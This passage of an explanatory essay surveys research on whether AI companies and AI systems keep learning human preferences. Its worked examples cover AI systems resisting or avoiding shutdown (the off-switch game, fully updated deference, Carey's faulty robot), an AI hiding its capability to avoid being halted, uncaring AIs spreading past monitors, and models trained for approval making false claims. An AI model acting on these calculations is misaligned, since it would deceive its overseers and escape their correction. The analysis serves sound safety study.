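It is harder to say whether getting the model back was good for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports a psychologist's view that feel-good hormones make it hard for people to let the model go. A novelist who used GPT-4o to try out plots had lost a useful tool. Someone who had come to rely on it for company may have been better or worse off without it. Both might cancel their subscriptions, so a company can't tell from cancellations which of them it is helping.

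OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the decision. The model's devoted users were unhappy again, TechRadar reports, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. By then only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could have been hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI also said these users' feedback had shaped its newer models, which let users choose a warmer style.

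In August, OpenAI was surprised by how much the model mattered to people. By January, it knew how few people still used the model, so it could disappoint them at little risk. Better knowledge of users can make a company more responsive to large groups and less responsive to small ones.

### When competition is enough

If one company misreads its users, a rival could win them over by understanding them better. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, competition can serve a user almost perfectly even if every company's goals differ from hers.

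In one of their examples, a doctor uses AI assistants supplied by drug companies. For illustration, suppose there are two companies, and each company's drug is best for half the patients. A patient gains 80 from the right drug and 40 from the wrong one. Each company cares about patients, but it also gains 30 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 30 when she prescribes its rival's.

| Advice the doctor follows | Average patient's gain | Company A's result | Company B's result |
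|---|---|---|---|
| Always prescribe A's drug | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Always prescribe B's drug | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Prescribe the right drug | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If A had no competitor, its assistant would always recommend A's drug. If A does this when B is competing, B can raise its own result from 30 to 80 by offering an honest assistant, which the doctor will choose because it is better for her patients. A can't win her back with biased advice, so she gets honest advice even though the company providing it would have preferred to give her different advice.

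The two companies' biases cancel out, so the average of their results equals the patient's gain. The theorem generalises this. Let u be the user's benefit from each possible action in each possible situation, and let U<sub>i</sub> be company i's. Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the companies' benefits, plus a constant, always stays within ε of the user's:

|Σ w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub> + c − u| ≤ ε,

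where the weights w<sub>i</sub> are not negative and add up to 1. The user compares the assistants, picks the one that would serve her best and uses only that one. In any equilibrium, meaning that no company could do better by changing its assistant while the others keep theirs, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant.

To prove this, suppose she were doing worse than that. Any company could then win her by offering the ideal assistant, which would raise her benefit by more than 2ε. The weighted average of the companies' benefits would also have to rise, so at least one company would gain by making the offer, which means the situation wasn't an equilibrium.

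A similar result holds if she consults all the assistants, as long as it makes no difference which of them gives her the best advice.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of badly aligned models can match human preferences. They gave a language model 100 versions of a prompt asking it to rate films as an average viewer would. The best weighted mix predicted people's average ratings with 71% less error than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than that version. The theorem requires only that the right weights exist, not that anyone knows them.

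AI companies may not have these reasons if they all share a bias. Suppose both drug companies gain 30 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug instead of exercise. No weighting of the companies can cancel that bias, so the smallest possible ε is 15, and the theorem guarantees only that patients do at most 30 worse than they could. AI companies may be in this position if they all profit when people spend more time with their assistants.

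The theorem also assumes that each company commits to how its assistant will behave, and that the user can work out which assistant is best for her and use it perfectly. It applies to one user, or to many users with the same preferences. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions and suggest designing markets that rely less on them.

### When competition rewards deception

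El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience that could easily misjudge them. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In another version, the models also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages.

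Models trained to predict the audience's thoughts did modestly better than the original models, winning 50.5–57.5% of contests against them, depending on the model and task. GPT-4o also flagged a higher percentage of the trained models' messages as harmful in nine of the ten comparisons below.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
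| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False claims in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone and the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 189% for Qwen's false claims on social media, but most of the rates started low and stayed low. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

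Models that learned to predict the audience's thoughts were slightly more persuasive on average than models that learned only from the audience's choices, but they were not consistently more or less honest. This is a small, direct example of models using a better understanding of people to win their approval.

The theorem and the experiment are consistent because they differ in what the user can judge. The doctor knows how well her patients would do with each assistant, so a company can win her business only by helping those patients. El and Zou's customers saw only the pitches, so a model could win them over by inventing a feature. Companies that want only customers would have to offer the best assistant if customers could recognise it, but otherwise they all have an incentive to exaggerate, and this shared bias doesn't cancel out.

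Competition should therefore make AI companies represent users well on tasks where people can quickly see the results. A programmer can run the code that two assistants write. A hospital can test several assistants on old cases before it signs a contract, which is close to what the theorem assumes. Someone asking whether to leave her husband can't compare how two assistants' advice would turn out, and may go back to the one that agreed with her. Independent tests of how accurate assistants are and how much they flatter users could help people like her, if they paid attention to the results.

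### Advertising and the cost of switching

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, and said that they would not influence the assistant's answers. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in October, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Friar gave shareholders a breakdown of revenue by consumers and businesses, which doesn't show how much came from advertisers.

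Advertising strengthens a company's incentive to model its users, because advertisers pay to reach people whose wishes the company understands. It also gives the company a reason to use that knowledge on the advertisers' behalf. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

Suppose a user asks her assistant for running shoes. One pair would be worth $30 more to her than it costs, and a second pair $22 more. The maker of the second pair pays the AI company $5 for each sale. The company earns $60 a year from her subscription, and recommending the second pair would raise the chance that she leaves by 5 percentage points. The company would lose an expected $3 in subscription revenue and gain $5 from the sale, so it recommends the second pair, and she is $8 worse off. If the recommendation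 raised the chance that she leaves by 10 percentage points, the company would expect to lose $6 and would recommend the better pair.

Users are less likely to leave over an AI's biased answers if they don't notice the bias. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues studied 179 people and a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements, and even preferred answers with hidden ones. A rival with unbiased answers might therefore win few customers.

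A user is also less likely to leave if it is hard to switch. An assistant that has spent years learning her tastes, her work and her family's allergies is more useful to her than a new one. The economist Paul Klemperer showed in the 1980s that when switching is hard, companies tend to compete intensely for new customers and exploit the ones they already have. An AI company could likewise represent new users faithfully and later represent them less well, as long as they lose no more from this than they would from giving up what its assistant remembers.

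Accurate knowledge of a user can weaken an AI company's reason to serve her, because that knowledge makes her more dependent on the company's assistant. Letting users take their history to a rival would reduce this effect, although the rival could then exploit the same knowledge.

### Bargaining together over data

People who can't gain much by leaving on their own might gain more by acting together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over the use of their data. These organisations could ask for payment, limits on how companies use the data, and reports on that use.

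The argument starts from the fact that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. One writer's refusal also makes little difference to a company that can learn the same facts elsewhere. Suppose an AI product is worth 1,000 with the work of 1,000 writers, 999.9 if any one of them withdraws and 700 if they all do. If each writer bargains alone, has the same bargaining power as the company and has no other use for the work, each gets half of the 0.1 their work adds, or 50 in total. If they bargain as a group with the same bargaining power, they get half of 300, or 150.

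Vincent and colleagues identify several obstacles to data producers bargaining as a group. Competition law may treat such groups as illegal cartels, so the researchers want regulators to declare when they are allowed. Nobody can yet reliably measure how much a particular dataset improves a model, so it is hard to know whether an offer is fair. The groups must also stop companies from getting the same data by other routes. The researchers admit in a footnote that a very powerful group could harm the market too.

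A group bargaining for users would give AI companies a reason to learn what its negotiators would accept, which may not be what its members want. In Brazil, unions won more of what women wanted only after changing who led them and what they asked for. Chatbot users probably disagree more than workers in one factory, since some would trade their data for a free service and others would refuse at any price.

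The leverage would also be hard to keep. Companies have already trained models on decades of writing, so a group formed now could mainly withhold new work. News, recent research and records of how people use AI would still be valuable because they keep changing. But the more AI companies can improve their models with automatically checked tasks and other models' judgments, the less a group could get for its data. Vincent and colleagues want people to start organising now, and the shift away from human ratings is a good reason to do so.

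## Would an AI that cares about people's preferences keep learning them?

AI companies mainly have reason to study customers who can cancel, employees who can resign and voters who can vote against a data centre. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to study everyone else too, because it would need to know what they wanted in order to do it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models such an AI mathematically, using what researchers now usually call an assistance game.

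### A goal the machine has to discover

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot, who both receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's preferences, which she knows but the robot doesn't. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each set of preferences she might have, and it updates these probabilities as it watches her. It doesn't adopt her desires as its own. For example, if she wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make it for her.

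The robot's care, α, is 1 in this game, so its reason to learn comes from its goal. The model includes neither independence nor bargaining weight, so a robot that needed nothing from her and could dictate every term would have as much reason to learn what she wanted as one that relied on her for electricity. In the hiring model, by contrast, the value of learning fell to zero as the AI stopped needing people.

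The person also has a reason to teach the robot her preferences. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, she makes two office supplies, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored what the robot would learn from her choice, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04, but the robot can work out that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

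The robot has to realise that the person is teaching it. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, what a robot learns from an action depends on how it thinks she would have acted if her preferences had been different. But people who deal with a caring AI have no reason to mislead it, because they do better when it understands them. Technicians who face a self-interested employer, by contrast, do better by hiding the lowest wage they would accept.

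That changes when the AI serves several people who disagree. Suppose moving an office would make Ana better off by 3 and Ben worse off by 4. An AI that adds up their gains and losses would not move the office, but Ana could get her way by making her gain look like 5. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a version in which people first reveal their preferences through their own choices. To exaggerate, a person then has to make a choice that is worse for them, so they have less reason to do it.

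### Why a caring machine would let people stop it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used this approach to study shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot considering an action can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose it and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the robot waits and she knows which case it is, she allows a good action and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 7 on average.

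| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for an informed person | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never loses by waiting for the decision of a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because her decision to press the switch depends on her preferences. If lightning cut the power instead, the robot would learn nothing about them.

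The table also shows that the robot gains less by asking her as its model of her improves. When its confidence rises from 70% to 99%, the value of her decision falls from 3 to 0.1. If waiting for her caused a loss of 0.2, the more confident robot would go ahead without her. It would care about her as much as before, but she would have lost some leverage, because the robot deferred to her only while she knew something it didn't.

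An AI that cares only partly about people would ask less often. With α at 0.2, the 3 units she gains from being asked count as 0.6 to the AI, and each unit of its own goals counts as 0.8. It would ask only if doing so set back its own goals by less than 0.75 units.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Suppose the person in the earlier example decides wrongly 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth 6.5 to the robot that is 70% sure, still more than acting. For the robot that is 99% sure, waiting is worth 9.4 and acting 9.8. In this simple case, a robot waits only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

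The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, but real mistakes follow more complicated patterns. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot has, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers could keep a robot uncertain about what people want so that it keeps asking them, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. A very capable AI would have many, so keeping it deferential would make it much less useful.

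They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the action only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself. In the example with a 5% error rate, waiting is worth 6.5 to the robot that is 70% sure. If it could find out for certain by reading her messages, it would get 7, so it would do better to keep her away from the switch.

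Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, call a broader version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them. It may also resist shutdown before that point if it expects to finish learning and then do better than they would.

An AI that stops asking people what they want may do little harm if it ends up with the right picture of their preferences. If it always knew exactly what they wanted, and did it, it wouldn't need to ask. But it could also stop asking while it was still wrong about what they wanted, and that would be dangerous.

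### Starting from the wrong assumptions

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates MIRI's objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI would try to learn the colour, but it wouldn't consider that people might not want the paperclips, because that isn't among the possibilities it started with.

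*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how a programming error can have the same effect. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to one type of person and −50 to another, and the two types are equally likely. In 10% of robots, a programmer has mixed up a plus and a minus sign, so the robot calculates that the risky action would be worth 54 to the second type.

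A faulty robot prefers the risky action whichever type of person it faces. Even if it learns her type perfectly, it will still ignore her orders, including an order to shut down. This leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would do better not to use such robots.

If the designers build in a rule that the robot must obey a shutdown order, she can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where she gives the order will do so, and she suffers the loss again. Carey concludes that uncertainty about preferences is no substitute for a shutdown button that works even when the rest of the program doesn't.

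Designers can make some errors less likely. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that robots obeyed less than they should have when they left out something people care about, and obeyed more when they also considered things people don't care about. Giving a robot too many possible preferences is therefore safer than giving it too few, though nobody can list everything that might matter.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an approach that doesn't rely on uncertainty. It would give an AI several separate goals in a strict order, so that the AI considers its task only after it has met its safety goals. This AI would accept shutdown however confident it was about people's preferences. But its obedience would no longer give it a reason to learn those preferences, so the reason would have to come from its task.

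### Knowing without caring

In an assistance game, the robot learns people's preferences in order to help them. Language models, however, acquire much of their knowledge when developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, including complaints, love letters, product reviews and arguments about housework. A model can't predict such text well without learning a lot about what people want, whether or not it ever tries to give it to them.

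An AI could understand that its developers had wanted something else and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. So even if an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what we meant by our instructions, it wouldn't necessarily do what we meant. Similarly, a salesman may know that a customer can't afford a car, but knowing this doesn't by itself give him a reason not to sell it to her.

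Writers on AI safety made this argument when many of them expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand. Developers now shape the behaviour of models that already understand a good deal about people, and it may be easier to train a model to pursue something it understands. But the training still has to succeed, because a model can understand what people want without being motivated to act on it.

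Models seem to know much more about people in general than about any particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to privacy. In the table, accuracy measures how close a prediction was to the person's answer, so predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the predictions captured differences between people.

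| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and politics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The long questionnaire improved accuracy by only 0.014 over having no information about the person, and did not clearly improve it over having 14 basic facts. It helped more with predicting who would give higher or lower answers than other people, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers was still weak. Earlier twins matched people's answers nearly as well as those people matched their own, but Peng and colleagues note that one of the main tests didn't measure how well a model would do with only basic facts.

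Individual tastes have also been hard to predict in other recent tests. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose which of two good answers met a particular user's criteria. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right up to 75.94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually had no information about the user, so Ma and colleagues attribute the models' success to an overlap between personal criteria and what people generally like.

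In *CIDER* (2026), GPT-5.4 was right 66–76% of the time when predicting what individual users would be willing to disclose, and it did better where users largely agreed than where they disagreed most. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) has the most demanding test, which uses pairs of images that two people ranked in opposite orders. A model trained for this task was right 61% of the time for people it had data on and 55% for new people.

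These results are modest, but larger models may well improve on them. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 models could simulate groups of people. Even the best models had limited ability, though performance rose steadily with model size. The paper also found a trade-off between the usual training that makes a model a good assistant and the model's ability to represent the range of human opinion. Training meant to make a model care about people could therefore leave it with a narrower idea of what they want.

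For now, a caring AI would still have good reason to ask people what they want. If it were 76% sure that an action was worth 10 to someone rather than −10, acting without asking would be worth 5.2 on average. Asking first would be worth 7.6, because the AI could skip the action if the person didn't want it. It would gain much less by asking about things nearly everyone wants, such as not being in pain.

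### Changing what people want

An AI that aims to satisfy people can learn their preferences or change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It finds that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it encourages her bad habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

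In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at 100. If the AI adds up how Bob feels at each moment, it does best by converting him whenever there will be more than two showings. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this incentive.

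The obvious remedy, judging everything by what people wanted at the start, can reinforce harmful beliefs. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, it would go on feeding them to him. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial wishes might encourage unhealthy thoughts that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whether a person's current or later preferences should count, and find problems with all of them. Some reward the AI for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want, and others make it so cautious that it often does nothing.

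They remain cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another without having solved this problem. For example, a friend who has promised to stop you from smoking usually has some idea of when to give in. But a friend has much less influence over you than an AI that talks to you every day and controls much of what you read.

Power therefore still matters for a caring AI, though not in the way it did in the hiring model. The more the AI can influence people, the more easily it can make them want what it already provides. Their preferences then become easier to predict, so it has less left to learn. This happened to the technicians who stopped minding night shifts because they couldn't refuse them.

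### Caring about a stand-in

Developers can't measure human welfare directly, so they train AI on things they can measure, such as ratings. Mohseni works out what happens if an AI comes to care about the measurement instead of about welfare. A number called the proxy's fidelity, ψ, gives the fraction of any change in welfare that shows up in it. If ψ is 0.5, making people better off by 10 units raises the measurement by 5. An AI with care α for such a proxy behaves in bargaining like an AI that cares about welfare itself to the degree

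αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

If α is 0.9 and ψ is 0.5, the result is about 0.82. Lowering ψ to 0.1 reduces it to 0.47. Even the drop from 0.9 to 0.82 halves the weight that the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goals, from nine times as much to four and a half times. It can also leave people worse off than before. Under the earlier assumptions, a fully independent AI with a capability of 10 and full bargaining weight needed care of about 0.84 to avoid this, so 0.9 would be enough if it measured preferences perfectly, but 0.82 is too low.

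This is a fairly mild case, because the rest of Mohseni's proxy is a constant that the AI can't affect. In practice an AI can often raise a measurement without helping anyone, or while harming people, as GPT-4o did when it earned approval by flattering its users. The formula doesn't cover that possibility.

Caring about a measurement also changes what an AI has reason to learn. An AI that cares about ratings has reason to learn what makes people give high ones, but not what is good for them.

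### Protecting people's choices instead of predicting them

An AI might serve people without knowing what they want by making sure they can get it for themselves. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that aims to keep people able to reach a wide range of goals but forms no beliefs about which of those goals they have.

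To measure a person's power, the AI considers every goal she might have and estimates how likely she would be to achieve it if she tried. In one version, it squares these probabilities and adds them up. If she can choose between two outcomes and is sure to get the one she picks, the total is 2. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, she has a 50% chance of reaching each of the four if she tries, and the total is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Squaring makes reliable options count for more, so the AI has a reason to reduce uncertainty.

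The AI then combines everyone's totals in a way that favours people with little power. In a simple version, it tries to minimise the sum of 1 divided by each person's total. Suppose Ana can reliably reach 2 goals and Ben can reach 8, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. Two more goals for Ana would reduce it to 0.375, while eight more for Ben would reduce it only to about 0.56, so the AI helps Ana. Heitzig and Potham have the AI pursue its aim only approximately, because pushing any measure to its limit can have bad side effects.

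In the data centre, such an AI would try to make sure that a technician could choose her own shifts, and wouldn't need to know whether she hated night shifts. If she changed her mind, she could change the rota herself, so the arrangement would respond to her preferences without the AI ever modelling them. The AI would also gain nothing by making her like night shifts, since her actual preferences don't affect its score.

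The AI would still have to learn a lot about people, including their habits, how well they reason, what they expect of one another and which social norms they follow. It assumes people expect the worst behavior it hasn't ruled out, so it has a reason to label its buttons clearly and promise to respond to certain commands.

The weakness of this approach is that some options matter much more to people than others. To a vegetarian, a canteen that serves ten meat dishes offers less than one that serves three dishes, one of them vegetarian. An AI that counted every dish equally would prefer the first canteen. Its designers could count options differently, but they would then have to decide which ones mattered, which is hard to do without learning something about what people want. Heitzig and Potham suggest only that such an aim might be safer than having AI pursue people's preferences directly.

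### Would the care last?

All of these proposals assume that developers can give an AI a lasting concern for people, which training doesn't guarantee. Mohseni notes that AI systems have already acted as if they had goals their developers didn't intend.

It is especially hard to know how a model would behave once it no longer needed people. That situation would be far from anything in its training, and developers couldn't easily recreate it in a test, because a model being tested is still under their control.

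Even if some AIs care about people, they may not be the ones that spread. In Mohseni's model of selection, caring AIs leave people a share of their resources, uncaring AIs leave them nothing, and both multiply in proportion to what they keep. Monitors sometimes catch an uncaring AI and take away a fraction of its resources. Uncaring AIs can spread through a population of caring ones whenever the chance of being caught times the fraction lost is smaller than the share that caring AIs leave to people.

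Suppose caring AIs leave people 20% of their resources. Monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30% of the resources of each one they catch, so the expected sanction is 15%. A caring AI keeps 80% of its resources and an uncaring one keeps 85% on average, so the ratio of uncaring to caring AIs grows by about 6% each round. If uncaring AIs started as 1% of the population, they would be the majority after about 76 rounds. To stop this growth, the expected sanction would have to exceed 20%, or more if caring AIs were more generous.

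The monitors may be AIs from the same population. Uncaring monitors don't report anyone, so detection gets worse as uncaring AIs spread. If the expected sanction would be 0.4 with only caring monitors, uncaring AIs die out when they make up less than half the population and take over when they make up more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

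If several AIs want people to do well, each may also leave it to the others to help, since it benefits when another AI gives people resources. Mohseni shows that an AI in this situation gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The AI that cares most might therefore support people almost alone, and its share of resources would shrink as it did so.

Even without official monitors, developers can sanction a model that treats people badly by retiring it, and customers can do so by no longer using it. But people can do these things only while they have some leverage. Although an AI that cares about people doesn't care any less when they lose leverage, the loss may well affect whether such AIs outnumber uncaring ones.

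The result also depends on the assumption that AIs spread by keeping resources for themselves. At present they spread because companies copy the models that sell, which can favour models that serve people well but also models that flatter them. Selection would be more of a threat if AI systems came to control their own resources and decide which systems to copy.

Selection could also weaken an AI's effort to keep learning people's preferences before it weakened how much the AI cared about them. An AI that relied on old information about what people want would save the resources needed to update it. Monitors could easily spot an AI that took everything for itself, but they might take years to notice one that still gave people what they used to want.

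## Can terms agreed early bind an AI that later grows stronger?

If developers can't be sure of giving an AI a lasting concern for people, people could try to secure good terms while the AI still needs them. The agreement would have to hold after the AI no longer had its original reason for making it. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem in wars and revolutions.

### Why a rising power can't make believable promises

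*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One answer is that states hide or exaggerate their strength and willingness to fight. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew their army was better than the Russians believed. The Russians would not have taken their word for it, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

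Better knowledge of the other side might prevent a war like that one, but it can't solve the commitment problem, another of Fearon's explanations for war. A state that is growing stronger may promise to keep today's borders, but nobody can make it keep its word once it is strong enough to demand more. Its neighbour may therefore prefer to fight now, even if each side knows exactly what the other wants. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938.

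Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the rising side in these models wants peace because it will be stronger later. They also note that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak but rising. If the models apply to AI, people have more reason than the AI to act first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems also create a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states before one of them develops superintelligence.

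Suppose the AI at the data centre and its technicians share 100 units a day, with 55 going to the AI and 45 to the technicians. The technicians can still block a plan to bring in robots. With the robots, the site would produce 200 units a day, and the AI could produce 180 without the technicians, who could still earn 10 elsewhere. To win their consent, the AI promises them 60 a day.

| What happens | AI | Technicians |
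|---|---|---|
| The technicians block the robots | 55 | 45 |
| The robots arrive and the AI keeps its promise | 140 | 60 |
| The robots arrive and the two sides bargain again as equals | 185 | 15 |

Both sides would gain if the AI kept its promise. But once the robots were running, the AI would gain 45 by breaking it. The technicians expect this and block the robots, which leaves them 15 worse off and the AI 85 worse off than if the AI could have bound itself. The AI may understand their wishes perfectly and be willing to satisfy them, but it can't convince them that it will still be willing later.

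The AI could try to compensate the technicians in advance. If the robots would cost them 30 a day for ten years, and they had one year left to block the plan, the AI would have to pay them 300 a day during that year. It earns only 55 a day, and could borrow the rest only from someone who trusted it to repay. If the robots came in stages that each cost the technicians 1 a day, the AI could afford to pay for each stage as it came. A sudden and lasting shift in power is therefore much harder to settle peacefully than a gradual one.

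### Halting development that could have helped everyone

Theorem 5 in Mohseni generalizes this example. People and an AI reach an agreement, and the people then decide whether to let the AI become more capable and independent. If they halt its development, the first agreement stays in force; otherwise, the two sides bargain again.

People halt development whenever they expect the second agreement to be worse for them than the first. If they would halt at one level of independence, bargaining weight and harm from a breakdown, they would also halt at any higher level. If the AI could bind itself to a later share, they would halt only if every later share that helped one side would hurt the other.

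In one of Mohseni's calculations, the AI becomes fifty times as capable and a breakdown becomes much more harmful to people. Mohseni varies the AI's later independence and bargaining weight across their full range. In 65% of cases with an uncaring AI, people halt development that could have benefited both sides. This share rises to 86% if the AI's care for people is 0.8, then falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. Moderate care makes the problem worse because it gives people a better agreement at the start, so they have more to lose by continuing development.

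People are right to halt in these cases, since continuing would leave them worse off. But they can decide well only if they know how capable the AI is. Mohseni's Theorem 6 describes when a capable AI would hide its capability. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, and tests catch half of all attempts to hide. Hiding is then worth 5 on average, so the AI hides if the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 5. An AI that cares about people may hide too, if it expects them to stop any AI they know to be highly capable. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

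He also recommends building ways to bind AI while people can still halt it. People would have to bargain for the terms, so they will get worse ones if they wait. The arrangement would also have to keep binding an AI that might later be clever enough to get round it.

### Giving people power instead of promises

Elites have sometimes solved a commitment problem by giving up power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that this is why several European elites let poorer men vote in the nineteenth century. The elites feared revolution and could have offered the poor money instead. But the poor could threaten revolution only occasionally, so they had no reason to believe the payments would continue after the danger had passed.

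For example, suppose the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of five. The elite can pay them up to 10 units in those years and pays nothing in the others. A successful revolt would give the poor 6 units a year. Over ten years, they can expect about 28 units if they accept the payments (10 immediately and about 18 later), but 60 if they revolt. If the elite gives them the vote and they use it to raise 7 units a year in taxes, they get 70, so they have no reason to revolt.

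If the poor could threaten revolt in four years out of five, payments could bring them as much as 82. The elite could then prevent a revolt without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this helps explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

People could lose their leverage over AI for good, so it may be more like the occasional threat of revolt. A promise of a basic income from AI profits would then be much weaker than lasting control over AI. The vote gave people a say in decisions nobody had yet thought of. The nearest equivalents for AI might be owning the chips and power stations it runs on, having the right to approve each major upgrade, or being able to shut it down.

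Each of these works only while someone can enforce it. Courts have to protect ownership, and an AI might find a way round a switch. The new voters of the nineteenth century were still workers and soldiers, so they could resist if the elite tried to take the vote back. But after federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the American South in 1877, southern states gradually took the vote from most Black men, although the Constitution still prohibited this.

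### Letting AI own property

People can't easily make believable promises to AI either. Under current law, a company may shut down or retrain an AI it owns, whatever it has told the AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this gives people and a capable AI with different goals a reason to attack each other. By an attack on the AI, they mean anything that stops it pursuing its goals, including retraining. They illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

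| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would each get if neither attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it and nobody to bring a lawsuit.

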